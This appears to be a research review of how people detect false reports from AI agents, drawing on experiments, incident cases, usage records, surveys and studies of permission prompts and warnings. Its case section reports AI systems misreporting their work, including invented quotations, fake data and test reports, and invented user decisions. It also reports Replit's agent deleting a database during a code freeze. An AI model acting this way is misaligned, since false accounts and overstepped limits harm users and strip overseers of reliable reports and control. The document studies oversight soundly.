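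In the first study, participants had the agent run three tasks at the same time: put a pizza in an online shopping cart, list the tuna appetisers on a recipe site, and work out what a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Of the 31 attempts that did not run out of time or hit technical problems, 16 ended with a wrong result.

One participant added garlic puffs and fries to the pizza order. According to the trace, the cart now held three items, and the participant read this and believed it. The cart in the browser held only two. This is the clearest example in these experiments of a user believing a false report of the system's actions, though we can't tell from a single case how often it happens. The report was also easy to check, because the cart was visible in the browser.

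In the aquarium task, the agent often failed to find the price for a child and estimated it instead. This happened in six attempts, and the participant noticed in only three of them. Participants complained that the trace was long and repetitive, particularly when they came back to a task after doing something else. Many looked mainly at the final result, or examined the trace only if the result seemed odd. One participant noticed that the agent wasn't using the official website and said this "kinda defeats the point", but decided to trust it anyway.

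In the second study, the researchers wrote three kinds of summary of the agent's steps by hand and asked 12 people, eight of them from the first study, to judge results that the agent had already produced. With one of these, a flowchart of the main actions with links to screenshots, participants caught only 39% of the wrong results. They often said they had accepted a wrong result because the process looked reasonable, and one wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did". But a flowchart can show that the agent opened the right page even when the agent then copied the wrong price.

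Plans can mislead people in the same way. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used an agent for six everyday tasks, such as buying foreign currency, setting alarms and planning a trip to Japan. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an old model, and acted only in a simulation. It wrote a plan for each task, and the researchers chose the tasks so that three plans were sound and three were flawed. Half the participants could edit the plans. Separately, half could approve, correct or replace each action as the agent carried it out.

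Participants said whether they trusted each plan to lead to a correct outcome. The published figures imply that those who couldn't edit the plans trusted sound and flawed ones equally often, 87% of the time.

Trusting a flawed plan was not always a serious mistake, because some flawed plans worked. With the flawed plan for paying off a credit card, the agent still got the right result about three-quarters of the time. The currency plan, however, put two transactions in one step, and the agent could perform only one action per step, so it always missed one of them. A tutorial had explained this rule, but 80% to 89% of the people who couldn't edit the plan still trusted it.

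Letting people edit the plans helped only a little with this task, raising the success rate from zero to between 10% and 13%. Editing also damaged sound plans, and success on the alarm task fell from about 92% to about 78%. Letting people intervene while the agent was acting helped more on the trip to Japan, where the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't fit the request, and success rose from under 5% to over 22%.

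Neither kind of involvement improved trust calibration. People trusted correct results and distrusted wrong ones about 65% of the time in all four groups. He and colleagues suggest that the plans were plausible enough to mislead people because they were neatly structured and covered most of the task's requirements. People can fix a mistake only if they notice it. The currency flaw depended on an unusual rule about steps, though, so people might do better with more ordinary mistakes.

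### Lists of requirements and assumptions

An interface can also show the requirements a result must meet instead of the steps the agent took. Another summary in the second study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues was a checklist of the task's requirements, followed by a list of the agent's assumptions. For a task comparing museum memberships, for example, the list might note that the agent had assumed there would be no guests. The remaining summary was a short text with phrases linked to screenshots.

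| Summary | Wrong results caught | Right results accepted | Average time spent on a wrong result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 7 min 7 s |
| Text with citations | 52% | 83% | 4 min 54 s |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 9 min 2 s |

The 39% and 65% are 9 and 15 out of 23 judgements. Each summary also came with its own tasks, so the flowchart's tasks may have been harder. People spent the most time on the list and turned to the full trace more often when using it than when using the other two summaries, so some of its advantage may come from the extra checking.

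Participants liked the list of assumptions, and some used it to find errors. They also liked that the checklist showed what the agent had failed to find. One participant said the other two summaries projected confidence "when there really wasn't any". The checklist has an advantage over a list of steps because it includes requirements even if the agent never dealt with them, which makes omissions visible.

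The third study was a fairer test. The researchers built the list into the trace and linked each requirement to the relevant screenshot and text. A green tick meant the agent had met the requirement, a yellow question mark meant it was unknown whether it had, and a red cross meant something contradicted it. Twelve new participants each checked four results with the ordinary trace and four with the new interface. Half the results were wrong, and the researchers balanced the tasks between the two interfaces.

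Accuracy rose from 72.9% with the ordinary trace to 77.1% with the new interface, or from 35 to 37 correct judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that the new interface didn't help participants catch more errors, since they caught 13 of the 24 wrong results with either interface. They rejected two right results with the ordinary trace and none with the new interface, which accounts for the two extra correct judgements. The new interface appeared to save time, since participants who caught an error took 230 seconds on average instead of 271, but with so few people this difference could also be chance.

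The new interface also changed how confident people were, as the following ratings on a seven-point scale show.

| Judgement | Ordinary trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a right result | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Accepted a wrong result | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Caught a wrong result | 3.54 | 4.23 |

With the ordinary trace, people who accepted a wrong result were less confident than people who accepted a right one, so acting only on results they felt sure about would have avoided some errors. With the new interface, people were about equally confident whether the result they accepted was right or wrong. That is worrying for a display meant to help people find errors, but the rise in confidence on missed errors is estimated from 11 judgements with each interface, and the plausible range runs from almost no effect to a very large one.

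The green ticks may be one cause, as Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest. They wrote the checklist by hand to imitate an automatic system, and they ticked every requirement that the agent claimed in its trace to have met, even if the claim was false. A checklist made this way for the pizza order would have had a tick beside "three items in the cart". The false claim would then have looked like a status message, which users may be even more inclined to believe.

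### Telling right from wrong, or accepting more

The next table compares several displays, each with a simpler one from the same experiment. The simpler display was the answer alone for the first seven and the ordinary trace for the last. The numbers are changes in percentage points.

| Display | Experiment | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Factual questions, 308 people | +11 | +5 |
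| Sources | Factual questions, 308 people | +6 | −10 |
| Explanation and sources | Factual questions, 308 people | +13 | −1 |
| Full reasoning | Exam problems, 25 people per display | +15 | 0 |
| Summary of the reasoning | Exam problems, 25 people per display | +6 | −3 |
| One-sided explanation | Exam problems, 25 people per display | +14 | +4 |
| Arguments for and against | Exam problems, 25 people per display | +7 | −7 |
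| Requirements and assumptions | Agent's results, 12 people | +8 | 0 |

The evidence that users can better tell right answers from wrong ones is strongest for links to sources. With links, people accepted more right answers and clearly fewer wrong ones, and the experiment was large enough to make chance an unlikely explanation. Showing arguments for and against an answer also increased acceptance of right answers and reduced acceptance of wrong ones, but a seven-point change means little in so small a sample, so this approach deserves a larger trial. One-sided explanations mostly raise acceptance. Showing the full reasoning also raised acceptance, although in the exam experiment the additional answers people accepted were right.

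If a tool is usually right, users who accept more of its answers will be right more often. If people responded to every tool as they did to Theta, then with a tool that is right 90% of the time, they would reach the right answer 72% of the time if it gave explanations and 69% if it gave sources. With a tool that is right half the time, the figures would be 48% and 53%. Explanations would do better once the tool was right more than about 75% of the time. This calculation treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. Where believing a false answer does more harm than doubting a true one, sources would remain the better choice up to a higher level of accuracy.

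There is less evidence about agents' reports. Nobody in these experiments planted false claims about completed actions and counted how many people believed them. The requirements list looked less promising when researchers tested it on the same tasks as the ordinary trace, and the plans and flowcharts gave people reasons to trust wrong results. Participants said they wanted to see what the agent assumed and what it couldn't find. Showing this can probably help, but it has not yet led people to catch more errors in a balanced test.

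Sources may have worked better than the other displays because someone other than the system wrote them, so they can contradict its mistakes. The equivalent for an action report would be a record that the agent didn't write, such as the shop's own list of the items in the cart.

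## What users do in practice: cases, usage records and surveys

In an experiment, researchers know which results are wrong and can count the ones users miss. Nobody has such a record for ordinary use, so the evidence comes from people who caught an AI tool making a false report and wrote about it, from developers' records of how people use their products, and from surveys.

### How people found out

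*AIer, AIer, pants on fire* (Clegg, 2025) recounts an exchange in which ChatGPT commented on essays Guinzburg had written herself, so she could check its comments against them. When she asked whether it was really reading the essays, it replied that it was reading "every word". After she pointed out quotations that weren't in her piece, it replied that it couldn't access the full text and had made assumptions. It got another essay wrong before it wrote that it had not read the piece and had pretended to. Her direct question produced a false assurance, and ChatGPT changed its answer only when she could show that a quotation was invented.

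Clegg, who doesn't know Guinzburg, cautions that an outsider can't verify the screenshots. ChatGPT called itself careless and dishonest, but Marcus argues that this confession, too, was just text that suited the context. The invented quotations are better evidence than the confession, which is another of ChatGPT's own reports about what it did.

Sam Coates, the deputy political editor of Sky News, had a similar experience in the same month. Coates (2025), *Can we trust ChatGPT despite it 'hallucinating' answers?*, describes how ChatGPT fabricated whole transcripts of a podcast that Coates presents, repeatedly defended them when challenged, and backed down only after Coates kept pressing. Coates and Guinzburg both knew the material because they had made it. If they had asked about someone else's work, the invented passages might have looked as plausible to them as real ones.

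The best-known case involves Replit, a service whose agent writes software from plain-language instructions. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who founded the software entrepreneurs' community SaaStr, posted about his experience as he built an app with it. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data* (2025) recounts his posts. On July 17 he called Replit the most addictive app he had ever used. A day later he wrote that it had been hiding bugs with fake data and fake reports, and "lying about our unit test".

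Lemkin then found that his database was gone. According to Fortune (2025), it held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, and the agent had deleted it during a freeze that was supposed to prevent changes. In an early post, Lemkin threatened "hell to pay" if Replit had deleted the database since his last session, which suggests that he noticed the data was missing before the agent explained anything. When he asked, the agent confirmed the deletion.

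The agent also told Lemkin that he couldn't get the data back, because Replit's rollback feature did not cover databases and the agent had destroyed every version. That was false, and SaaStr later wrote that the rollback had worked. Lemkin could have checked the claim in Replit's quick-start guide, which stated that a rollback also reverses database changes, as The Stack points out. He seems to have believed the agent, according to The Stack.

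This false report made the agent's conduct look worse than it was. Training that rewards apparent success doesn't obviously explain such a report, and a user who expects false reports to make the tool look good would have had no reason to doubt it. The widely repeated counts of lost records may also be unreliable, since Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* attributes them to the agent's own confession. There is better evidence for the deletion itself, since Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded to it by announcing several changes, including automatic separation of test databases from live ones.

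In another case, described by the researchers who found severe overselling in 1.8% of real coding sessions, an agent falsely reported what its user had chosen. It was supposed to interview the user about a planned product and record the answers for other agents to follow. The tool for asking questions was broken, and all sixteen questions got empty replies. Each time, the agent reasoned as if the user had chosen a particular option. It saved these choices to a file of decisions and listed about a dozen of them in a summary. The user was confused and asked where the answers had come from, since nobody had asked any questions.

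This is the best documented of these cases because the transcript confirms what happened. The false report was also about as easy to detect as one can be, because the user only had to remember that they had not been interviewed. If the file had gone straight to the other agents, they would have treated the invented decisions as fixed.

In a more recent case, from November 2026, Matt Smith of the investment firm Rebellionaire posted screenshots of a conversation with an AI agent that had ordered him 72 eggs. Landymore (2026) reports in *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy* that the agent correctly said it had put four cartons of 18 in the cart. When Smith asked why, it found no note explaining the number and suggested that it had misread the line for eggs in a photo of his shopping list. Smith replied that his list had no line for eggs. The agent then said it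 had added them for no reason.

Smith could tell from the delivery that the order was wrong, but he needed the shopping list to tell that the agent's explanation was also wrong. If eggs had been on the list, the agent's claim that it misread the number would have sounded reasonable, and Smith could not have tested it. The agent also referred to "the cart you checked out". If that is accurate, Smith had a chance to see the four cartons before he paid and missed them.

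Guinzburg, Coates, Smith and the developer each knew something that the report contradicted, and Lemkin found out about the rollback by trying it. The wording of the report did not reveal that it was false in any of these cases. These examples fit the argument that people notice a false statement when it conflicts with what they already know.

### The claims that leave no case

Cases can show how people detect false reports but not how often, because nobody writes about a false report they didn't detect. *The model will tell you it worked when it didn’t* (Leth, 2026), a post by the developer Roland Leth about building software with AI, gives the example of a website feature that notified search engines when a page changed. The feature reported how many pages it had submitted, but the number was how many it had tried to submit, and the search service was rejecting all of them. Leth discovered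 this only while looking for something else.

Another control reported clearing stored copies of pages that didn't exist. Leth went back through a quarter's notes and found three features with the same defect, a pattern that had gone unnoticed at the time. In these examples, the false message came from the finished software, not from an agent's closing summary. So even ordinary status messages may deserve less trust when an AI agent has written the program, because a message that counts attempts as successes can look like any other.

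Detected cases may also mislead readers about which false reports are common. Suppose AI tools make 1,000 false reports, 100 of them about something the user wrote and 900 about material the user has never seen. If users catch half of the 100 and 1% of the 900, they catch 50 and 9. About 85% of the detected cases would then concern the user's own work, although only 10% of all false reports do. A reader of the published stories could easily conclude that AI tools mostly make false reports about things their users know well.

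Whether a case gets published also depends on who reports it and how interesting it is. Lemkin and Coates had audiences before anything went wrong, and a story about 72 eggs is more likely to interest readers than one about an unread appendix. The stories don't give the total number of uses, so readers can't calculate a rate from them.

Tang and colleagues searched for developers' objections, and the overselling study compared agents' statements with transcripts. Both used the same public collection of sessions, so researchers could estimate how much users miss by taking the sessions where the transcript contradicts the agent and counting how many users objected. Nobody seems to have published that figure. It would leave out users who noticed and said nothing, but it would at least include reports that nobody questioned.

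### Checking inside the conversation

Usage records include conversations in which nothing went visibly wrong. For its AI Fluency Index, a measure of how skilfully people work with its assistant Claude, Anthropic (2026) analysed 9,830 conversations from one week in January 2026, all with several exchanges. A language model recorded whether the user in each one showed any of 11 behaviours, such as giving examples, checking facts or asking Claude to explain its reasoning.

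Claude produced an artifact, such as code, a document or an interactive tool, in 1,209 of the conversations. Anthropic compared these with the other 8,621.

| What the user did | Difference when Claude produced an artifact (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Clarified the goal | +14.7 |
| Specified a format | +14.5 |
| Gave examples | +13.4 |
| Refined the work over several exchanges | +9.7 |
| Identified missing context | −5.2 |
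| Checked facts | −3.7 |
| Questioned the reasoning | −3.1 |

People who wanted an artifact gave more direction and did less visible checking. The drops are small, but chance is an unlikely explanation. With samples of this size, the margin of error on a difference is at most about 3 points either way, and smaller for behaviours that few users show. (This treats the conversations as independent, which is not quite right if some people contributed several.)

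Users who refined the work over several exchanges were 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning as users who didn't, and refinement was more common in conversations with artifacts. If refinement were all that mattered, users would have questioned the reasoning about 9% more often in those conversations. They did so less often, so something else about those conversations seems to discourage questioning.

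Anthropic offers three explanations. Users may see no need to question a polished result because it looks finished. They may use artifacts for jobs where facts matter less, such as designing a screen layout. Or they may check the result in ways the conversation doesn't show, such as running the code, testing the app or showing a draft to a colleague.

The data can't show whether polish discourages people from checking or whether they check outside the chat, and only the first would be a reason for concern. Splitting the artifacts by type could help. If people check outside the chat, checking in the chat should fall most for code and apps, which users can run, and less for documents. If polish discourages checking, it should fall for documents too, and a reader of a well-formatted report would be at more risk than someone whose program crashes.

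The index is also uncertain evidence of how people treat an AI's reports of its own work, because it doesn't separate doubts about a fact from doubts about whether Claude did something. Some of the behaviour it counts, such as asking the model to explain itself, would do little to expose a false report, because the user only gets another statement from the same source. This happened to Guinzburg when she asked ChatGPT whether it was reading her essays. Users learn much more by running the code, but the index doesn't record whether they do.

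Anthropic says its users that week were probably early adopters who were already comfortable with AI. Because only conversations with several exchanges were included, the data also leaves out anyone who left after the first answer, whether to rely on it or to check it elsewhere.

### Supervising an agent with experience

With an agent, users can also watch the work and stop it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how this oversight changes as people gain experience with Claude Code, its coding agent. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. Users can switch to full auto-approve, which lets it act without asking, and can interrupt it at any time.

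Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in roughly 20% of them, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among people with around 10 sessions to around 9% among more experienced users. A turn runs from when Claude Code starts working until it stops, and the median turn lasts about 45 seconds.

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users approve actions one at a time and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic concludes that experienced users aren't necessarily giving up oversight, and that being able to intervene at the right moment matters more than approving every step.

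The switch to auto-approve may explain some of the rise in interruptions, because users who approve each action can stop the agent by refusing one, while users on auto-approve have to interrupt it. But the switch could explain the whole rise only if interruption rates differed enormously between the two groups. Suppose each group's rate stays fixed, sessions contain equal numbers of turns, and the share of sessions on auto-approve doubles from 20% to 40%. For interruptions to rise from 5% to 9% of turns, users would have to interrupt 1% of turns when approving by hand and 21% on auto-approve. That is possible, but it seems more likely that experienced users also interrupt more often than newer users who approve actions the same way.

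The shift toward auto-approval could reflect calibration or habit. Well-calibrated users would use auto-approve where the agent rarely fails and interrupt when it is making a mistake. Habit would also increase auto-approval, because approval prompts are tiresome and users need to change the setting only once. Anthropic notes that part of the shift may come from users configuring the product to suit their preferences.

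The interruptions are better evidence for calibration, since a user who had stopped paying attention would interrupt less. Users also interrupt more on complex tasks, where mistakes are presumably more likely, though this may only be because such tasks take longer. Claude itself sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, users supplied missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to continue alone.

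Other figures in the study suggest that difficult work is supervised less closely than simple work. Among developers who build their own products on Anthropic's models, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic points out that approving every step becomes impractical when there are many steps. That is a good reason for users to supervise less closely, but it is unrelated to how reliable the agent is on those tasks.

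The comparison by experience may also partly reflect which users kept using the agent. It covers people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published the study five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have favoured auto-approve from the start, and people who disliked the agent's work may have left before reaching 750 sessions. Following the same users from their first session would show how much individuals change.

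Among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Users who judge a tool accurately would respond roughly this way to an improvement, but complacent users would intervene less even if the tool hadn't improved. The two averages don't show whether the interventions people dropped were ones they no longer needed.

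To settle the question, a researcher would need to know how often the agent failed in sessions with and without auto-approve, and whether users tended to interrupt it just before or during a mistake. Even manual approval doesn't prove that users are scrutinizing the agent's actions, because they can approve every prompt without reading it.

Interrupting is also of limited use against false reports of work, because it happens before the report exists. A user who watches the agent can see which files it opens and could later compare them with its claims. But an agent that opens one file out of 240 and stops will finish early and may look efficient, so its user has little time to interrupt and no reason to complain that it is slow.

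### What people say about trust and checking

Usage records can't show what people believed or did elsewhere, so researchers also survey users. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, nearly all in Germany and Switzerland, about ChatGPT and its hallucinations (plausible but false statements). The survey ran from December 2024 to January 2025 and used mostly open questions. Five participants had never used such a tool and answered only a question about why they hadn't.

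About two-thirds of participants said they had experienced hallucinations, 18% said they hadn't, and 14% weren't sure. One unsure participant hadn't noticed any but couldn't rule them out. The same is true of anyone who has noticed none and has no other way of detecting them. When asked how hallucinations had affected their trust, 49% reported no change, 20% a minor decrease and 31% a significant loss.

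Of the participants, 38% said they always verify what ChatGPT tells them, 51% said they do so selectively, and 11% said they never do. A quarter said they decide when to check based on the likely consequences of an error. One participant's rule was to check more when a mistake would matter more, when they knew less about the subject, and when the answer seemed less logical.

That is a sensible policy for factual answers. But several participants relied mainly on whether an answer seemed strange, which works poorly for reports of actions. Leth observes that false reports of success read like true ones, and that skimming success reports becomes a habit because they are often correct. Leth still skims them, usually late in a session when things have been going well.

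Ryser and colleagues conclude that hallucinations lead people to calibrate their trust to the context instead of distrusting the tool altogether. Their evidence supports the claim about distrust better than the claim about calibration. The survey did not measure how reliable ChatGPT was on participants' tasks, so it can't show whether their trust was well calibrated. A participant who reported no change in trust might have expected errors all along, or might have learned nothing from them.

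Some of what they call calibration also seems to concern stakes. One participant trusted the information "100%" if it was fine to be wrong and 70% to 80% if it had to be correct. Needing an answer more doesn't make it less likely to be true, so this person was probably describing how much evidence they want before acting on it. That can reasonably vary with the stakes, but it concerns reliance rather than trust.

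The most relevant answers concern what people assumed ChatGPT had done. One participant said they did not check its answers because they trusted that it had taken the information from valid Google sources. Others said they always verify the output but also admitted relying uncritically on ChatGPT's summaries. A summary implies that the system read the text, so these people apparently checked factual claims but took it for granted that ChatGPT had done the reading. They were too few to establish a pattern, and the survey did not ask about this directly.

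Some of the reported loss of trust came from the survey itself, which included an example of a hallucination. One participant wrote that the example made every earlier answer feel insecure. Another, who had used ChatGPT to summarise many texts, wondered about giving it up. The researchers recruited participants through their university, LinkedIn and e-mail, so the percentages may not hold for the wider public.

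Larger surveys appear to show much less checking. Ryser and colleagues cite a 2025 global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, which found that 66% of employees relied on AI output without verifying its accuracy, and over half reported mistakes at work from relying on it too much. They also cite the accounting firm EY's *AI Sentiment Index* for 2025, which found that fewer than a third of users regularly verify AI-generated content. In Germany, the figure was 27%.

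These results are closer to the smaller survey than they seem. The 51% who check selectively and the 11% who never check make up 62% who leave at least some answers unverified. That is close to the 66% in the global study, if its respondents meant that they sometimes rely on unchecked output. Similarly, the 38% who always check is not far above EY's figure for people who check regularly. Depending on the wording, the same population could be reported as nine in ten users checking AI's answers or as two in three not checking them.

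### What people say and what the records show

Anthropic's finding that people check less when Claude produces an artifact doesn't show that the 38% who say they always check are exaggerating, because the survey counted people and the Fluency Index counted conversations in which checking was visible. Someone might have 20 conversations a week and look up the answers from the two that matter in a reference book. That person could truthfully claim to check selectively, but the index would record 20 conversations without a fact check.

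Comparing when people check more or less is easier than comparing how much they check. People say they check more when an error would have worse consequences. In the usage records, users visibly check less when the AI is producing something for them to keep or use, and they are less involved in more complex tasks. If finished documents and complex tasks tend to be more important, people's behaviour contradicts what they say. But a finished document can be something minor, such as a birthday card, and people may check important work outside the chat, where the records would not show it.

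Experiments give some reason to suspect that people check AI answers less than they say. When Kim, Vaughan and colleagues gave people links to the sources of an AI system's answers, most never opened one. The participants were answering a researcher's questions and had little to lose, so they may be more careful about their own taxes or health. They also hadn't been asked beforehand how often they check, so their behavior can't be compared with what they would have said.

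A bigger gap is that neither the surveys nor the usage records show how often users check an agent's account of its own actions. The survey questions refer to "information", "outputs" or "content", so someone who looks up every fact can answer "always" without ever having wondered whether the tool opened the file it summarised. The Fluency Index doesn't count such doubts separately, and the autonomy study records interventions during the work but not checks on the report that follows.

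Ryser and colleagues suggest comparing survey answers with chat logs. A developer could do this with its own staff. Anthropic (2025), for instance, surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, interviewed 53 people and studied internal usage of Claude Code. To learn how users check an agent's account of its work, researchers would need to ask people how they do it, then log which files, test results or web pages those same people open after the agent's final message.

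## Permission prompts, warnings and statements of uncertainty

Many users don't check an AI tool's work unless something makes them stop. Developers therefore interrupt them with permission prompts, warnings and phrases such as "I'm not sure". These interruptions may help users spot wrong actions and answers, or may only make them feel more careful or better protected.

### Approving actions one at a time

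Until August 2026, Claude Code asked users by default to approve each action. Anthropic then made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on most of its paid plans. In this mode, an automated check allows actions that look safe and blocks those that look risky. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the evidence behind the change.

Users had been approving 97% of the prompts about single actions but rejecting 39% of the plans Claude presented. Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many people click through by reflex. The rate alone can't show this, because someone who read every prompt carefully would also approve 97% if that share of the commands were harmless, and Anthropic accepts that most were probably routine. The higher rejection rate for plans gives Anthropic's reading some support, but people may reject a plan simply to get it revised. Rejecting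 many plans also doesn't mean that people spot the bad ones. In the experiment by He and colleagues, people who couldn't edit the agent's plans trusted sound and flawed ones equally often.

Anthropic's better evidence comes from an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each coding session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

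| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed the command | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers rejected only 6 of the 116 commands that the check missed, so using the testers as a second check would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers also rejected fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Researchers call this decline approval fatigue. Some of the decline may reflect which testers reached 50 prompts, if those who clicked fastest got through the most. Fatigue also explains only part of the failure. Even early in a session, the testers approved about 83% of dangerous commands, so shorter sessions alone would not have made them good reviewers.

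The comparison has several weaknesses. Anthropic was justifying a change to its own product, and it built the check that did so well. The testers worked in a test environment with no project of their own to lose, and they may have assumed that nothing there could do real damage. They also knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the check blocked in the experiment, and a check that blocked every command would have caught 100% of the harmful ones. Still, the gap between 14% and 89% is so wide that correcting for these weaknesses would probably narrow it rather than reverse it.

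Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model classified 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval as containing a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence because users weren't randomly assigned to a mode and the percentages cover only flagged sessions. The difference could come from the kind of work people did or from which sessions were flagged.

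### Fewer prompts and clearer prompts

An independent experiment found that people were much better at refusing unwanted actions, but it did not support the idea that fewer prompts make them more alert. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the assigned tasks, and the other seven went beyond them, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

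One group approved or denied all 18 actions and blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones. A second group reviewed only ten actions, including all seven unrequested ones, because a model approved the other eight. This group blocked 53.9% of the unrequested actions. Cutting the prompts from 18 to 10 therefore didn't help people catch more of them, although 18 prompts may be too few to cause fatigue.

A third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about, and blocked only about 40% of unrequested actions overall. People in all three groups reported feeling highly in control. Writing rules did not reliably make people feel more in control than the other designs did, and how in control they felt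 did not indicate how many unrequested actions they blocked.

Approving an unrequested action wasn't always a mistake. In the group that decided on everything, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight, a call many travellers might welcome. The study measured whether people kept the assistant to its task, but some may not have wanted to limit it that way.

Yan's participants had a further advantage over Anthropic's testers, since their prompts described each action in plain language, with the amount, recipient or data involved, which is easier to judge than a command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and traced 105 of them partly to failures of user review. In 80 cases users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt lacked information they needed (some reports involved both). For instance, a request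 to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code the script contains to run. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products show only a raw command on one line.

People say they check some permission requests more carefully than others. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about prompts. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third had become less careful over time, but 76.6% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. If so, a 97% approval rate doesn't show how carefully people check the few risky requests. However, Anthropic's testers approved most of the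 plainly dangerous commands, so either people overstate how careful they are or they are more careful on their own machines.

None of this research tested whether people believe what an agent says it has done. An agent asks permission before it acts, so it never asks about an action it skips, and no prompt could have alerted a user that Claude Sonnet 5 had left 239 proofs unopened. Prompts might help indirectly, because someone who has approved every command may remember that none of them ran the tests, and so doubt a report that the tests passed. Users lose that clue when commands are approved automatically.

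In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 62.6% of practitioners said they had doubted whether agents were doing what they claimed. One interviewee steps in when an agent "claims to have done something but doesn't show me the changes". Missing evidence is a better signal than how confident the message sounds.

### Warnings

A warning can cover reports and answers as well as proposed actions. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate or planning a trip, with agents that the researchers had secretly compromised to mislead or harm the user. Each person did three of nine tasks and saw one kind of warning: a notice at the start, a reminder beside every reply, or an alert that halted the work when the agent's output looked suspicious.

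Among people who saw the notice, 8.6% spotted something unusual, compared with 20.0% for the reminder and 25.0% for the alert. The share who also correctly identified the problem was 2.7% with the notice and 17.2% with the alert. The alert seems to have improved detection, but most people still missed the problem after it stopped them.

The experiment leaves some doubt about how much the warnings did. Every group saw a warning, so it can't show whether the opening notice was better than nothing. Only 24% of the people shown the notice registered it. Every task involved a compromised agent, so false alarms couldn't be counted, and the researchers treated "unsure" as noticing something. A warning could therefore have raised the share counted as noticing just by making people unsure about everything, though this wouldn't explain the rise in correct descriptions. The paper gives two conflicting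 sets of group sizes, and with either set the difference between the reminder and the alert could be due to chance.

Besides interrupting people, the alert showed them where to look, which may also help explain why it did best. It appeared when something seemed wrong, whereas the notice and the reminder appeared regardless.

Many of the people who noticed nothing wrong trusted AI agents more after the experiment, and the increase was larger with the reminder and the alert than with the notice. One participant wrote that the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". People seem to have taken the warning as a sign that the system was protecting them. Warnings can reasonably reassure users, but these users had just missed the problem.

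Whether an alert helped also depended on how easily people could follow it up. On a web search task, 9.8% of people who saw the notice spotted a problem, compared with 50% of those who saw the alert. On a travel task, where checking meant working through the itinerary, the figures were 7.9% and 15%. One set of group sizes puts 60 people in the alert group. If that is right, only about 20 of them did each task, so these percentages are rough. Li and colleagues conclude that a warning should interrupt people and give them something easy to check. Many reports of work give people nothing easy to check.

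*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a much larger experiment, in which 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with a sycophantic chatbot, one inclined to tell users what they want to hear. Some saw a banner above the chat throughout. A banner disclosing only that they were talking to an AI made no clear difference to their opinion of it. Banners that warned of sycophancy made the chatbot seem less objective, and the most explicit one lowered ratings of its answers by about a seventh of a standard deviation. The banners had limited effect on how much the chatbot's advice swayed people.

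Users can't tell which sentence to doubt from a banner that never changes, or from the standard disclaimers under chatbots' answers. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) points out that these disclaimers often appear repeatedly across many kinds of response.

### When "I'm not sure" carries information

A statement of uncertainty can be more selective than a disclaimer, but it helps only if it appears more often with false statements than with true ones. For example, if an agent makes 100 reports, of which 80 are true and 20 are false, adding "I'm not sure" to some of them helps only if a larger share of the false reports than of the true ones carry the phrase.

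| Where the phrase appears | False reports among those with the phrase | False reports among those without it |
|---|---|---|
| 30% of true and 30% of false reports | 6 of 30 (20%) | 14 of 70 (20%) |
| 10% of true and 60% of false reports | 12 of 20 (60%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |

In the first case, a user who checks only the reports with the phrase finds no more false ones than a user who checks the same number at random, and a user who trusts a report because it lacks the phrase is misled. In the second case, checking 20 reports uncovers 12 of the 20 false ones.

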